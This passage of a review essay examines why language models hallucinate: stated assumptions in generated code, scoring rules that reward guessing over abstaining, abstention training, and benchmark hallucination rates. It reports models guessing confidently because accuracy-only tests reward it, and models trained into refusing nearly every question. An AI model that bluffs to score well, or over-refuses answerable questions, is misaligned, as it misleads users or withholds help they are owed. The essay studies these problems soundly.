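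These two documents are broadly consistent with the calculation above. A model should assume one reading when it is much more likely than the others, and ask when the request is truly ambiguous or the action is hard to reverse. Neither company gives a threshold, so two models could follow the same guidance and behave differently.

OpenAI has also released a feature that falls between asking and assuming. Since March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking has been able to show a plan in ChatGPT when it starts work. The model doesn't wait for permission, but a user who reads the plan can catch a wrong assumption and redirect the model before it finishes a long answer based on it.

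### AssumptionMiner

Wu's *AssumptionMiner* (2026) presents the most detailed system for stating assumptions, which works on computer code. Wu argues that programming research has mostly taken the first of the two routes that Stoica and colleagues describe, asking clarifying questions. Such questions address what might matter, whereas a list of assumptions drawn from finished code shows what the model decided.

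Wu defines an implicit assumption by three conditions:

- The prompt doesn't state it.
- The code behaves as if it were true.
- At least one alternative would also satisfy the prompt but produce meaningfully different code, meaning code that behaves differently on at least one input that the prompt allows.

The main example is the request "Implement a user authentication system that checks credentials and returns a session token." A typical program of fewer than a dozen lines makes at least five assumptions. It hashes passwords with MD5, which is no longer secure. Its session tokens are plain random identifiers that never expire. After three failed attempts, it raises an error with no further information. It keeps sessions in memory, so they disappear when the program stops, and it searches them one by one, which becomes slow as their number grows.

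A program may pass its tests even if it does things the user didn't ask for. Wu calls such code "working-but-wrong". Pass@1, the usual measure of execution error, would count it as a success, so stated assumptions could reveal problems that this measure misses.

Short programs have the same problem. GPT-4o wrote seven lines of code to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target, and the code reflects four choices that the prompt didn't specify. It returns the positions of the numbers rather than the numbers, stops at the first matching pair, returns an empty list if there is none, and uses extra memory to run faster.

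AssumptionMiner works in three stages after a model has written the code. In the first, a language model receives the original prompt and the code and lists every design decision the prompt did not require, with a realistic alternative for each. It then converts the list into records, each containing one assumption, a possible reason for it, and ratings of the model's confidence and the severity. Each assumption is also assigned to one of six categories: input validation, data format, error policy, persistence (how the program stores data), performance, or security.

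The second stage links each assumption to the lines of code that carry it out. The program splits the code into grammatical parts, such as assignments and function calls, and searches for words from the assumption's description in the parts where that category of assumption usually appears. If a matching part is too long, the program keeps only the lines that contain those words.

In the third stage, the developer reviews the assumptions on colour-coded cards and changes any that are wrong. A language model then rewrites only the linked lines, with five lines of context on either side. If the developer replaces MD5 with bcrypt, a more secure method, the model rewrites the password function and leaves the session code unchanged.

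### What the F1 scores measure

Wu tested the system on 180 programming tasks. GPT-4o drafted the reference lists, which contain 676 assumptions, an average of 3.8 per task. Two developers, one of them an author of the paper, checked the lists for the 30 tasks written for the benchmark. The other 150 tasks come from HumanEval and MBPP, two well-known sets of programming problems, and nobody checked their lists by hand.

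The main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), or 2PR / (P + R). Precision is the share of listed assumptions that match the reference, and recall is the share of reference assumptions that the system found. F1 is low if either one is low. If the reference has four assumptions and the system lists five, of which three match, precision is 0.60, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67.

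The best result that didn't involve GPT-4o came from combining two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, with a precision of 0.810, a recall of 0.823 and an F1 of 0.816. GPT-4o scored 0.884, but Wu treats this as secondary evidence because GPT-4o also wrote the reference lists.

The score of 0.816 is less impressive than it looks, because a match only requires the right category. If the reference assumption is that the code returns an empty list when it finds no pair, any listed assumption about error policy counts as a match. Input validation, error policy, performance and data format each appear in 75% to 86% of the tasks. A program that always listed one assumption from each of those four categories, without reading the prompt or the code, would match about 572 of its 720 entries and have an F1 of about 0.82, the same as the best pair of open models.

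Wu therefore also reports a stricter score, for which the two descriptions must refer to the same decision. A program accepts pairs whose similarity in meaning is above a threshold, and it agreed with human judgment on 24 of 30 examples. Under this rule, F1 for the two open models falls to 0.662, which implies that about 450 of the 689 assumptions they listed matched the reference. The remaining third or so had no match, and the lists also missed roughly a third of the reference assumptions.

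### Visibility and errors

Wu measured how well the system found assumptions, linked them to code and limited the size of a revision. None of these measurements shows that developers ended up with fewer errors.

In the revision test, GPT-4o replaced the most severe assumption in each of the 180 programs with an alternative. The edit distance in the table is roughly the share of characters that changed.

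| Method of revision | Edit distance | Revised programs that compile |
|---|---|---|
| AssumptionMiner | 0.244 | 83.3% |
| Edit the whole program in place | 0.306 | 100% |
| Regenerate the function | 0.549 | 100% |
| Rewrite the prompt and start again | 0.574 | 100% |

AssumptionMiner made the smallest changes, but 30 of its 180 revised programs no longer compiled, mainly because one change broke code elsewhere. For example, switching to bcrypt could break a line that returned "False" for a bad password under the old method. The other methods produced no such failures. Compilation failures were the only execution errors Wu measured, and targeted revision produced more of them than asking a model to edit the whole program.

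Compiling also doesn't show that a revised program follows the new assumption. Wu didn't run functional tests, so some of the programs that compiled may have ignored the assumption or implemented it incorrectly. The links between assumptions and code were often wrong too. On the tasks that people had checked, the system located 56.9% of assumptions accurately enough to count, slightly fewer than a simple keyword search (60.6%). Using Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to find the lines raised the system's share to 64.2%.

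Many of the assumptions would not have caused errors anyway. Of the 676 assumptions, 151 are about performance, and two programs that differ only in speed will often give the same output. Performance choices arguably fail Wu's third condition, unless running time counts as behaviour.

### Whether the list is complete

A model can't state an assumption it doesn't detect. If it interprets "championship" in only one way, it will report no assumption, and its answer will look like a reply to a clear question. Users who are used to seeing assumptions listed may even trust such an answer more, because they could take the absence of a list to mean that the model made no assumptions.

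Under the strict score, a third of the reference assumptions were missing, which shows that this is a practical problem, at least for the two open models. The true share could be higher, because recall only counts assumptions that GPT-4o included in the reference. It could also be lower, because the similarity measure sometimes fails to match two descriptions of the same decision.

The rarest categories are among the most serious. The benchmark contains only five security assumptions, too few for a reliable estimate. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B found three of them and listed four others that matched nothing. A list that includes the output format but omits the insecure passwords could do more harm than good if the developer thinks it is complete.

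Defenders can reply that an incomplete list is better than none. A model that guesses silently reveals none of its assumptions, and one that asks questions covers only the gaps it thought of in advance. Wu has some evidence for this from a preliminary test on 30 tasks, in which a model was asked what questions it would put to the user before coding. Scored as a list of assumptions, its questions had an F1 of 0.37, compared with 0.59 for AssumptionMiner's method. The comparison favours AssumptionMiner because its model could read the finished code, but that is also an advantage of stating assumptions afterwards.

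Listing every assumption may not even be desirable. The benchmark programs average 10.7 lines and 3.8 assumptions. At that rate, a 1,000-line program would contain about 355 assumptions, and few people would read them all. Severity ratings could put the important ones first, but the model assigns the ratings, so a developer who reads only the top few relies on those ratings being right.

### Whether it reports what drove the output

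A stated assumption can misdescribe the output. In one of Wu's examples, the extractor listed the assumption that tokens expire after an hour, but the code had no expiry. This is an ordinary hallucination, and it appears in the note meant to help the user find mistakes. Wu attributes such cases to language models' tendency to overstate security concerns when they audit code, and suggests making the model point to evidence in the code before it lists a security assumption.

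A stated assumption can also describe the output correctly but give the wrong reason for it. AssumptionMiner's records include a field for why the model made each choice, but the extractor is given only the prompt and the finished code, so the reason it records is a plausible reconstruction. Several models produced lists of assumptions for the same benchmark programs, and at most one of them can have written any given program. Wu leaves why a model makes a particular assumption to interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model.

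For code, defenders can reasonably reply that a developer needs to know that the program uses MD5, and can confirm it by reading the relevant line. Why the model chose MD5 doesn't affect the security of the passwords.

The reply is weaker for ordinary answers. Suppose a model writes "assuming you mean annual revenue, the richest club is Leicester City", but it picked the club because its training data contained an article about the owners' wealth. The user can see how to read the answer, but the stated assumption had little to do with how the model produced it. The answer would be true only if Leicester happened to have the highest revenue too, and the user could not tell from the sentence whether it did.

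Changing the assumption partly tests whether it influenced the answer. If the user says "I meant the owners' wealth" and the model names the same club for the same reasons, the stated assumption may have had no influence on the first answer. This isn't proof, because one club can be richest on both measures. The test works better over many questions whose correct answers are known to differ between readings, and it could show how often a model's stated assumptions affect its answers.

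### Whether readers check it

Stating assumptions is no better than guessing silently if users skip over them. In the first row of the calculation above, users would have to catch 70% of wrong assumptions for stating assumptions to beat asking for clarification.

The experiment by Zheng and colleagues gives a rough idea of how attentive people are. Without clarifying questions, participants accepted 39% of the faulty answers unchanged, so at most 61% of the mistakes prompted any correction, which is below the 70% threshold. However, the experiment does not measure d directly, because nothing in those answers drew attention to the mistake. A stated assumption shows readers where to look, and it usually concerns what they meant, which they know better than anyone.

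That advantage disappears when the assumption is technical. A traveller knows whether they plan to fly or drive, but a beginner who asks for a login system may never have heard of MD5, and will probably accept "passwords are hashed with MD5" as a sign that the program protects them. AssumptionMiner is meant to help by colouring severe assumptions red and listing alternatives such as bcrypt. Wu didn't test this with users, and leaves its effect on developers' decisions to future studies.

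Stoica and colleagues cite a similar problem with an Air Canada chatbot, which gave a customer the wrong policy on whether a ticket could be refunded. Air Canada eventually had to honour what the chatbot wrote. If the chatbot had stated which kind of ticket it was assuming, the customer could have corrected that detail, but not the chatbot's error about the policy.

Companies also have a reason to keep assumptions short or leave them out. OpenAI advertised a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant partly by saying it reduced unnecessary caveats that interrupt a conversation. Most readers probably prefer that, but a model trained to drop caveats has to distinguish useless ones from those that would show the user it had misread the question.

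The defenders' best reply is that much depends on where the assumption appears. People can easily skip a list at the end of a long answer. In the Venice example, the assumptions are in the same sentence as the answer, so anyone who reads the duration also reads that it is for a flight. A sentence can hold two or three assumptions this way, but not the hundreds in a large program, where developers may have to rely on tests to find the choices they never read about.

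## The case that hallucination comes from missing knowledge and from scoring

Clarifying questions and stated assumptions deal with gaps in the request. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech trace hallucination to two causes that operate even when the request is complete. Some facts appear too rarely in the training text for a model to learn them, and most tests that developers use to compare models give a lucky guess more credit than "I don't know". If these causes account for most hallucination, neither asking questions nor stating assumptions can remove much of it.

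Kalai and colleagues first published this argument as a preprint in September 2025. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 under the title *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*. A 2025 review, *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, separates hallucinations caused by vague or misleading prompts from those that originate in the model. Kalai and colleagues' argument concerns the second group.

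### Why pretraining leads to errors

Developers first pretrain a model to imitate a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which further training turns into a chatbot. Kalai and colleagues consider whether a base model would still produce falsehoods if every statement in its training text were true. The model could avoid falsehoods by always replying "I don't know", but then it would imitate the text poorly.

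Their proof compares writing with an easier task, which is judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are plausible falsehoods chosen at random. Any base model can serve as the judge. One calculates the probability that the model would write each statement, and counts the statement as valid if that probability is above a cut-off of 1 divided by the number of possible falsehoods. The model's error rate as a writer then has a lower limit:

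err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes a falsehood, and err_iiv is the share of test statements it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?"). |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, so |V|/|E| is small when erroneous statements far outnumber valid ones. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and their total probability in the training distribution.

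The judge can make two kinds of mistake. If it accepts a falsehood, the model writes that falsehood with a probability above the cut-off. If it rejects a truth, the model gives that truth very little probability, and most of the missing probability goes to falsehoods unless the model gives too much weight to the statements the judge accepts, which δ measures. The factor of 2 comes from truths and falsehoods each making up half of the test.

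Suppose a model has to state the birthday of someone who doesn't appear in its training data, and it gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is 1/364. Every date falls just below it, so the judge rejects them all, including the right one. Right answers make up half of the test, so the judge is wrong on half of it. The formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.73%, and the actual rate is 364/365, also 99.73%.

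Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining. If it were large, the model could imitate its training text better by simply rescaling the probabilities of all statements above the cut-off, and pretraining tends to find such simple improvements. They reprint an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, and less closely afterwards.

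### Facts that appear once

The result about rare facts applies when no pattern links one fact to another. For example, a model that hasn't read a person's birthday can't work it out from other people's birthdays. But models can write correct sentences they have never seen, because grammar has patterns.

Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong if 20% of the birthday facts in its training text appear exactly once. The model may well have memorised the facts that appear once, but their number indicates how many other facts the text left out. Suppose someone reads 1,000 mentions of birthdays, 200 of which are about people mentioned only once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the chance that the next mention is about somebody new is roughly 20%. The model can only guess a new person's birthday, and nearly every guess is wrong.

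The full result has correction terms:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In this formula, sr is the share of training examples whose fact appears once, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. The result holds with at least 99% probability. For birthdays, 2/|E| is only about 0.005, but the next term can be large. With a million examples it is about 0.12, so if 20% of facts appear once, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8%. With 100 million examples, that minimum rises to about 18%. The simple version of the claim therefore best applies to very large collections of facts.

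Kalai and colleagues also prove that some well-calibrated model nearly matches this limit. Such a model could recall everything it has seen and guess at the rest.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also discusses causes other than missing facts. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the model DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, although there is only one. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and counted correctly. The paper attributes V3's mistake mainly to the model being poorly suited to the task. Models can also repeat errors in their training text, fail on unusual questions, or face problems that no computer can solve in a reasonable time. None of these causes depends on a gap in the request, and asking the user to clarify the "DEEPSEEK" question would not have helped.

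The formulas apply to base models, and a chatbot can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. For this reason, in their summary for OpenAI, they reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, though they accept that no model will answer every question correctly. Other researchers have published proofs that hallucinations are inevitable, but they use different definitions.

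### How tests reward guessing

Later training could teach a chatbot to abstain whenever it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to because of how developers measure progress. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A model with a 10% chance of being right earns an average of 0.1 points by guessing and 0 by answering "I don't know."

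Under these rules, a clarifying question also scores 0 if the test ends with the model's first response, so a model selected for high scores would learn not to ask. Asking raises the chance of success from pa to a only if someone replies. Here p is again the probability that the most likely reading is right, and a is the probability of answering a clear request correctly. The rules don't discourage stating assumptions, because doing so leaves the score unchanged.

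Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests, and nine graded answers only as right or wrong. These nine included SWE-bench, which checks whether a change to a program passes its tests, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. In the tenth, WildBench, another language model grades replies from 1 to 10, but the grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair reply containing a hallucination.

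Choosing a model by accuracy alone can favor one that gives more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than a small version of GPT-5. But o4-mini answered 75% of the questions wrongly, while the GPT-5 model abstained far more often and made fewer mistakes, according to IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*.

### Penalties for wrong answers

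The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and tell the model the size of the penalty. Each question would come with an instruction for the model to answer only if its confidence is above t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

This penalty makes answering worthwhile only when confidence exceeds t. If c is the probability that the answer is correct, the expected score from answering is c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t), which is positive only when c is greater than t. The table applies the rule to a model that is 70% confident.

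| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.20 | "I don't know" |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.00 | "I don't know" |

The 2025 preprint gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds. The difference matters in this example because a penalty of 2 would make the expected score 0.10, so the model should answer.

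Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and several school and university entrance exams have used them. Kalai and colleagues also recommend that tests state the penalty in each question's instructions, and that established tests such as SWE-bench adopt these explicit penalties, because they believe that adding a few specialised hallucination tests would have little effect on which models look best. The *Nature* version calls tests that disclose their scoring "open-rubric" evaluations.

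Telling models the penalty for wrong answers makes the test fairer. If evaluators hide the penalty, their choice of penalty partly decides which model wins, because harsher penalties favour more cautious models. If they state it, one model can do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers. Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioural calibration. Evaluators can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates at different thresholds, without asking the model for a numerical confidence.

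The experiments for the *Nature* version tested four frontier models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions under different instructions about abstaining, according to *Reproducing the experiments*, the notes with the code. The replies were graded with SimpleQA's standard grading prompt. Because the questions stay the same, a change in how often a model abstains can be attributed to the instructions rather than to harder questions.

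An open rubric removes the disadvantage of asking for clarification, but it doesn't by itself create an advantage. If a clarifying question scores 0, the same as "I don't know", a model gains nothing by asking unless the test lets it answer afterward. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of guessing what an ambiguous request means (p = 0.6) and a 90% chance of answering correctly once it knows (a = 0.9). With a confidence threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A guess has only a 54% chance of being right, so the model should abstain and score 0. If it can ask and then answer, its expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3, or 0.6. If a is only 0.3, the model should say "I don't know" even after clarification, so it scores 0 whether or not it can ask.

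### Errors that depend on what the user meant

Kalai and colleagues define an error using only the prompt and the response. Under the heading "latent context", they acknowledge that this leaves out some mistakes. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about cellphones. Nothing in the prompt or the response makes the answer false, so their definition doesn't count it as an error. They suggest that later work could add hidden context, which the model can't see but evaluators could use to judge its answers.

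None of the formulas above would count the answer "Leicester City" to the question about the richest club towards err either, because the error is one of interpretation. The formulas therefore can't show how common such errors are or whether asking for clarification would prevent them.

The theory is therefore compatible with using clarification to reduce interpretation errors, but doesn't support using it to reduce knowledge errors. A clarifying question could establish which Adam Kalai the user means, but the model would still have to guess his birthday if it never appeared in the training text.

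The paper's formulas give an average error rate over a fixed distribution of prompts, and clarifying a prompt changes that distribution. A clarification might turn a question about an obscure person into one about a famous namesake, whose birthday appears many times in the training data, or it might do the reverse. The paper therefore doesn't rule out reducing false answers with better prompts, although some people cite it as evidence that this is impossible.

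### Training models to abstain

If grading encourages guessing, rewarding abstention in training should reduce guessing. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* with two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, using multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams with "I don't know" as a fifth option. During reinforcement learning, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1, and abstaining earned a reward r that they varied.

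This works much like an open rubric. If an answer has probability c of being right, giving it earns 2c − 1 on average. Abstaining earns r, so answering is better only when c is greater than (1 + r)/2. The table lists this threshold with Qwen's results, including selective risk (the error rate among attempted answers).

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Selective risk |
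|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, no option to abstain | – | 67.5% | 32.5% | – | 32.5% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% | 39% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% | 36% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% | 18% |

At the highest reward, wrong answers fell by about two-thirds. Abstaining at random on 41% of the questions would have left the selective risk unchanged, so the model must have had some signal of which answers were doubtful. But it also gave up many correct answers, and its accuracy fell from 67.5% to 48.0%. On a test that counts only accuracy, training would appear to have made the model much worse. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, its score rises from −30 to 17 points per 100 questions.

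With a reward of 0, the model abstained on 16% of the questions, but its remaining answers were no more reliable than before training. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

Such training can easily make a model abstain too often. Granite, the smaller model, abstained on 7% of the questions when the reward for abstaining was −0.25, on 78% when it was 0, and on all of them when it was 0.3. It got about 47% right before training, so if it couldn't tell which of its answers were correct, always abstaining was the best response to a 65% threshold.

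Open-ended mathematics was harder because Granite almost never said "I don't know" at the start, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward. Wrong answers still fell from 50% to 34%, but only because the model solved more problems. When Jha and colleagues first taught it to abstain by replacing a random 30% of the training answers with "I don't know", it abstained on 39% of the problems and got 35% right and 26% wrong. A more careful method, which replaced only the answers to questions the model had got wrong, did worse. The model abstained on 44% of the problems, but 61% of the answers it gave were wrong.

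In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched inside ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters for the point that determines whether a model answers. Just before a model writes its first word, it scores every possible next word. They took the highest score for a word that starts an answer and subtracted the highest score for a word that starts an abstention. A positive difference predicts an answer, and the predictions matched what the models wrote in 97.6% of cases.

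Nguyen and colleagues used questions with no definite answer and questions whose supporting passage was missing. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of these, ranging from 11% for a Qwen model to 41% for a small Gemma model. Yet the difference in scores was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, so the models contained some information about which questions were answerable. Parts of the earlier layers pushed towards answering, and parts of the later layers pushed against it too weakly. Making the later parts up to 1,000 times stronger barely reduced the unsupported answers.

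A small separate program read the activity of these parts and decided whether the model should answer. This improved the accuracy of that decision by 12.2 percentage points and reduced needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5. So some models could abstain more accurately without learning any new facts. The result may not carry over to birthdays, because a model could process a question that nobody can answer differently from one whose answer it never learned.

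### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful recent figures on guessing. It introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The researchers work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. According to the company's *AA-Omniscience* page, a language model generated the questions from published sources under a procedure meant to make them unambiguous. If the procedure worked, the test measures knowledge errors almost exclusively, and clarifying questions would rarely help.

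The hallucination rate on this test is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions the model answered correctly. Artificial Analysis divides the number of wrong answers by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. A rate of 80% means that when the model doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one 80% of the time. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

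In April 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, with 57% correct, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 56%. Money.it's *Il modello più costoso del mondo è anche il più allucinato* reports a hallucination rate of 86% for GPT-5.5 and 50% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. GPT-5.5 therefore gave far more wrong answers, despite giving almost the same number of correct ones.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* replaced the first version in October 2026 and removed questions that had become too easy, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the April ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy and Gemini 4 Carbon the highest net score. The values marked "about" in the table are derived from the published scores.

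| Model | Test version | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | First | 57% | 86% | about 37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | First | 56% | 50% | about 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | about 69% | about 22% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | about 59% | 11% | about 5% |

Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher if wrong answers carry no penalty, but Gemini 4 Carbon overtakes it once the penalty exceeds about half the credit for a correct answer. At that penalty, answering is worthwhile only if a model is more than roughly 35% sure. Most people would want it to be much surer than that on a question about medicine or law. For a user who checks every answer anyway, though, the additional correct answers from Claude Fable 5.1 may matter more.

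Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its net score was below the third-highest, which was 46, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. Its low hallucination rate therefore came with many abstentions or partial answers.

Developers' own figures are harder to interpret. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement at first gave the model a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that OpenAI changed this to 2% later that day and lowered the figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available models' performance. Astra has the lower rate in both sets of figures, but a rate that can halve within hours depends a lot on how OpenAI measures it. A rate of 2% on OpenAI's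 measure also doesn't mean that Astra guesses less than Gemini 4 Argon, unless the two companies use the same questions and divide by the same total.

### Objections to the incentive account

The argument about scoring proves that guessing is the best strategy on a right-or-wrong test, but not that such tests made any particular model guess. Developers don't necessarily train models on the tests they publish, and a base model might guess because people rarely write that they don't know something. Jha and colleagues partly answer this objection, since changing only the reward for abstaining changed how often the same model guessed. However, they used much smaller models than people normally use and altered the training reward directly, whereas published tests influence training only through developers' choices.

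Recent progress can count for or against the account. Kalai and colleagues argued that extra hallucination tests wouldn't be enough while the main tests still rewarded guessing. AA-Omniscience is one such extra test. When it launched in November 2025, even the best models had net scores only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Less than a year later, one model scored 54 on a version without the easiest questions. Companies may have reduced guessing because a prominent test now penalised it. That would support the idea that incentives matter but weaken the claim that the main tests have to change first. Better knowledge also raises the net score, so not all of the improvement comes from abstaining. The most accurate model still gives a wrong answer to about two-thirds of the questions it can't answer correctly, as one would expect if accuracy still brings prestige.

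Nguyen and colleagues treat hallucination as a failure of control, not of knowledge, because their models often answered despite internal signs that they shouldn't. Their account conflicts with any claim that missing knowledge is enough to explain hallucination, but it fits the scoring argument well, since training that rewards guesses could teach a model to override such signs. They also say that training and evaluation tend to reward guessing, although their experiments don't test where the models' tendency to answer despite these signs came from.

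Web search lets a model look up rare facts it never learned, such as a birthday, but it doesn't eliminate hallucination. Researchers at EPFL in Switzerland and two German institutes tested models on HalluHard, a set of 950 questions on law, medicine, research and programming, each with two follow-up questions. Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without search and about 30% with it, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. On the research questions, search cut citations of sources that don't exist from 38.6% to 7%, and claims that the cited source didn't support from 83.9% to 29.5%.

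Kalai and colleagues had said that search would not be a complete solution, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. That explains only some of these errors. In others, the model found a real source but attributed details to it that weren't there, although the correct information may have been on the page. Pressure to give a full answer might explain such mistakes, which rare facts and ambiguous questions don't explain very well. The researchers did find that models that reasoned for longer wrote more detailed answers, with more claims that could be wrong.

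Penalties might also make models refuse too often. Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, told a podcast that a model which answers "I don't know" to everything isn't very useful. The results for Granite-3.3-2B show that the risk of too many refusals is real. Open rubrics are partly a response to this risk, because a user or company could ask for bold answers in one setting and cautious ones in another. Changing pretraining instead might be riskier. Santosh Vempala, one of the four authors, told IBM that penalising "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction during pretraining might have other undesirable consequences.

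Even a perfectly enforced confidence threshold removes only the errors where the model's confidence falls below it. A model whose training data repeats a false claim in hundreds of places may be 95% confident in that claim. It would then answer under any of the penalties in the table above, and it would have no reason to ask the user a question first.

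## How much factual error comes from missing information

Models give false answers even to complete questions, for the reasons in the previous section. Missing information adds errors, and researchers have tried to measure how many. Some compare models' answers to vague and clear questions. Others take one question, add or remove a detail, and see whether the answer changes.

Watson and colleagues made the largest comparison of vague and clear questions, with nearly 370,000 queries from 13 question-answering datasets. GPT-4o answered six paraphrases of each query, and they called the query safe if none of the answers counted as a hallucination, borderline if one to three did, and risky if four or more did. Vague queries tended to be riskier, but they may have differed from clear ones in many other ways, including format. Of the queries that came with a supporting passage, 8.0% were risky,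 compared with 44.5% of open questions without one. If vague queries are more common among open questions, format explains part of the association.

The odds ratio of 2.38 mentioned earlier isn't adjusted for format or dataset, but vague queries were still riskier when Watson and colleagues adjusted for both. Another possible reason vagueness and difficulty go together is that GPT-4o also decided which queries lacked specificity, and it may have been more likely to call a query vague when it didn't know the answer. The researchers present their results as associations and don't claim that vagueness caused the errors.

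### The same question with and without its subject

Sadi and colleagues avoided this problem by using each question as its own control. They took 142 factual questions from three established tests and removed the main person, place or thing from each, but kept the same correct answer. A question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They registered their hypotheses and planned analysis before scoring any replies. Five open-weight models answered both versions of every question, which gave 710 replies per version.

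| Outcome | Complete question | Subject removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Asked or declined | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Selective risk (errors among attempted answers) | 39.1% | 52.0% |

When the subject was missing, the models asked for it or declined to answer about a third of the time. As a result, wrong answers fell slightly as a share of all questions, but they rose as a share of the questions the models answered. Whether missing information increased error therefore depends on which rate is used. Correct answers changed most, falling by 28 percentage points.

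The same pattern appears in the 469 cases where a model answered both versions of a question. This check matters because selective risk could mislead if the models happened to guess on unusually hard questions. In 97 of these cases, the model was right with the subject and wrong without it, and in 20 the reverse was true. The published totals imply that it was wrong both times in about 147 cases. So roughly 60% of the wrong guesses made without the subject were on questions that the model also got wrong with it.

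Across all attempted answers, the odds of an error were 1.69 times as high when the subject was removed from the question. In a statistical model that accounts for differences between questions and between language models, they were 4.12 times as high. The first figure is smaller because many questions were so easy or so hard that removing the subject hardly changed the result.

| Model | Asked or declined | Selective risk, complete | Selective risk, subject removed |
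|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.1% | 41.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.4% | 38.6% | 50.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31.7% | 40.0% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 35.9% | 34.5% | 50.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 35.2% | 40.7% | 43.5% |

All five models asked for clarification at about the same rate, but selective risk rose by 18 points for Gemma 3 and by only 3 for Nemotron. Each model guessed on fewer than 100 questions, so chance could account for some of that spread.

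### Errors on complete questions

Even when no information was missing, 39.1% of the attempted answers were wrong. Asking for clarification about the subject could not have prevented these errors, because the question already named it.

The figure depends heavily on the choice of questions. Fourteen questions came from a multiple-choice exam and referred to answer options that the models never saw, so even their "complete" versions were missing information. Without those 14, selective risk was 34.1% for complete questions and 48.8% with the subject removed. The models got 18.4% of the complete trivia questions wrong, compared with 45.3% of the complete questions from TruthfulQA, a set designed to draw out popular misconceptions.

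Sadi and colleagues also compared specialist questions with general ones. Among the questions they attempted, the models got 57.4% of the specialist ones and 34.0% of the general ones wrong. Removing the subject from a question multiplied the odds of an error by almost the same factor in both groups, which is consistent with missing knowledge and missing information being separate causes of error. However, more than half of the specialist questions came from TruthfulQA, so many of them were more misleading than obscure.

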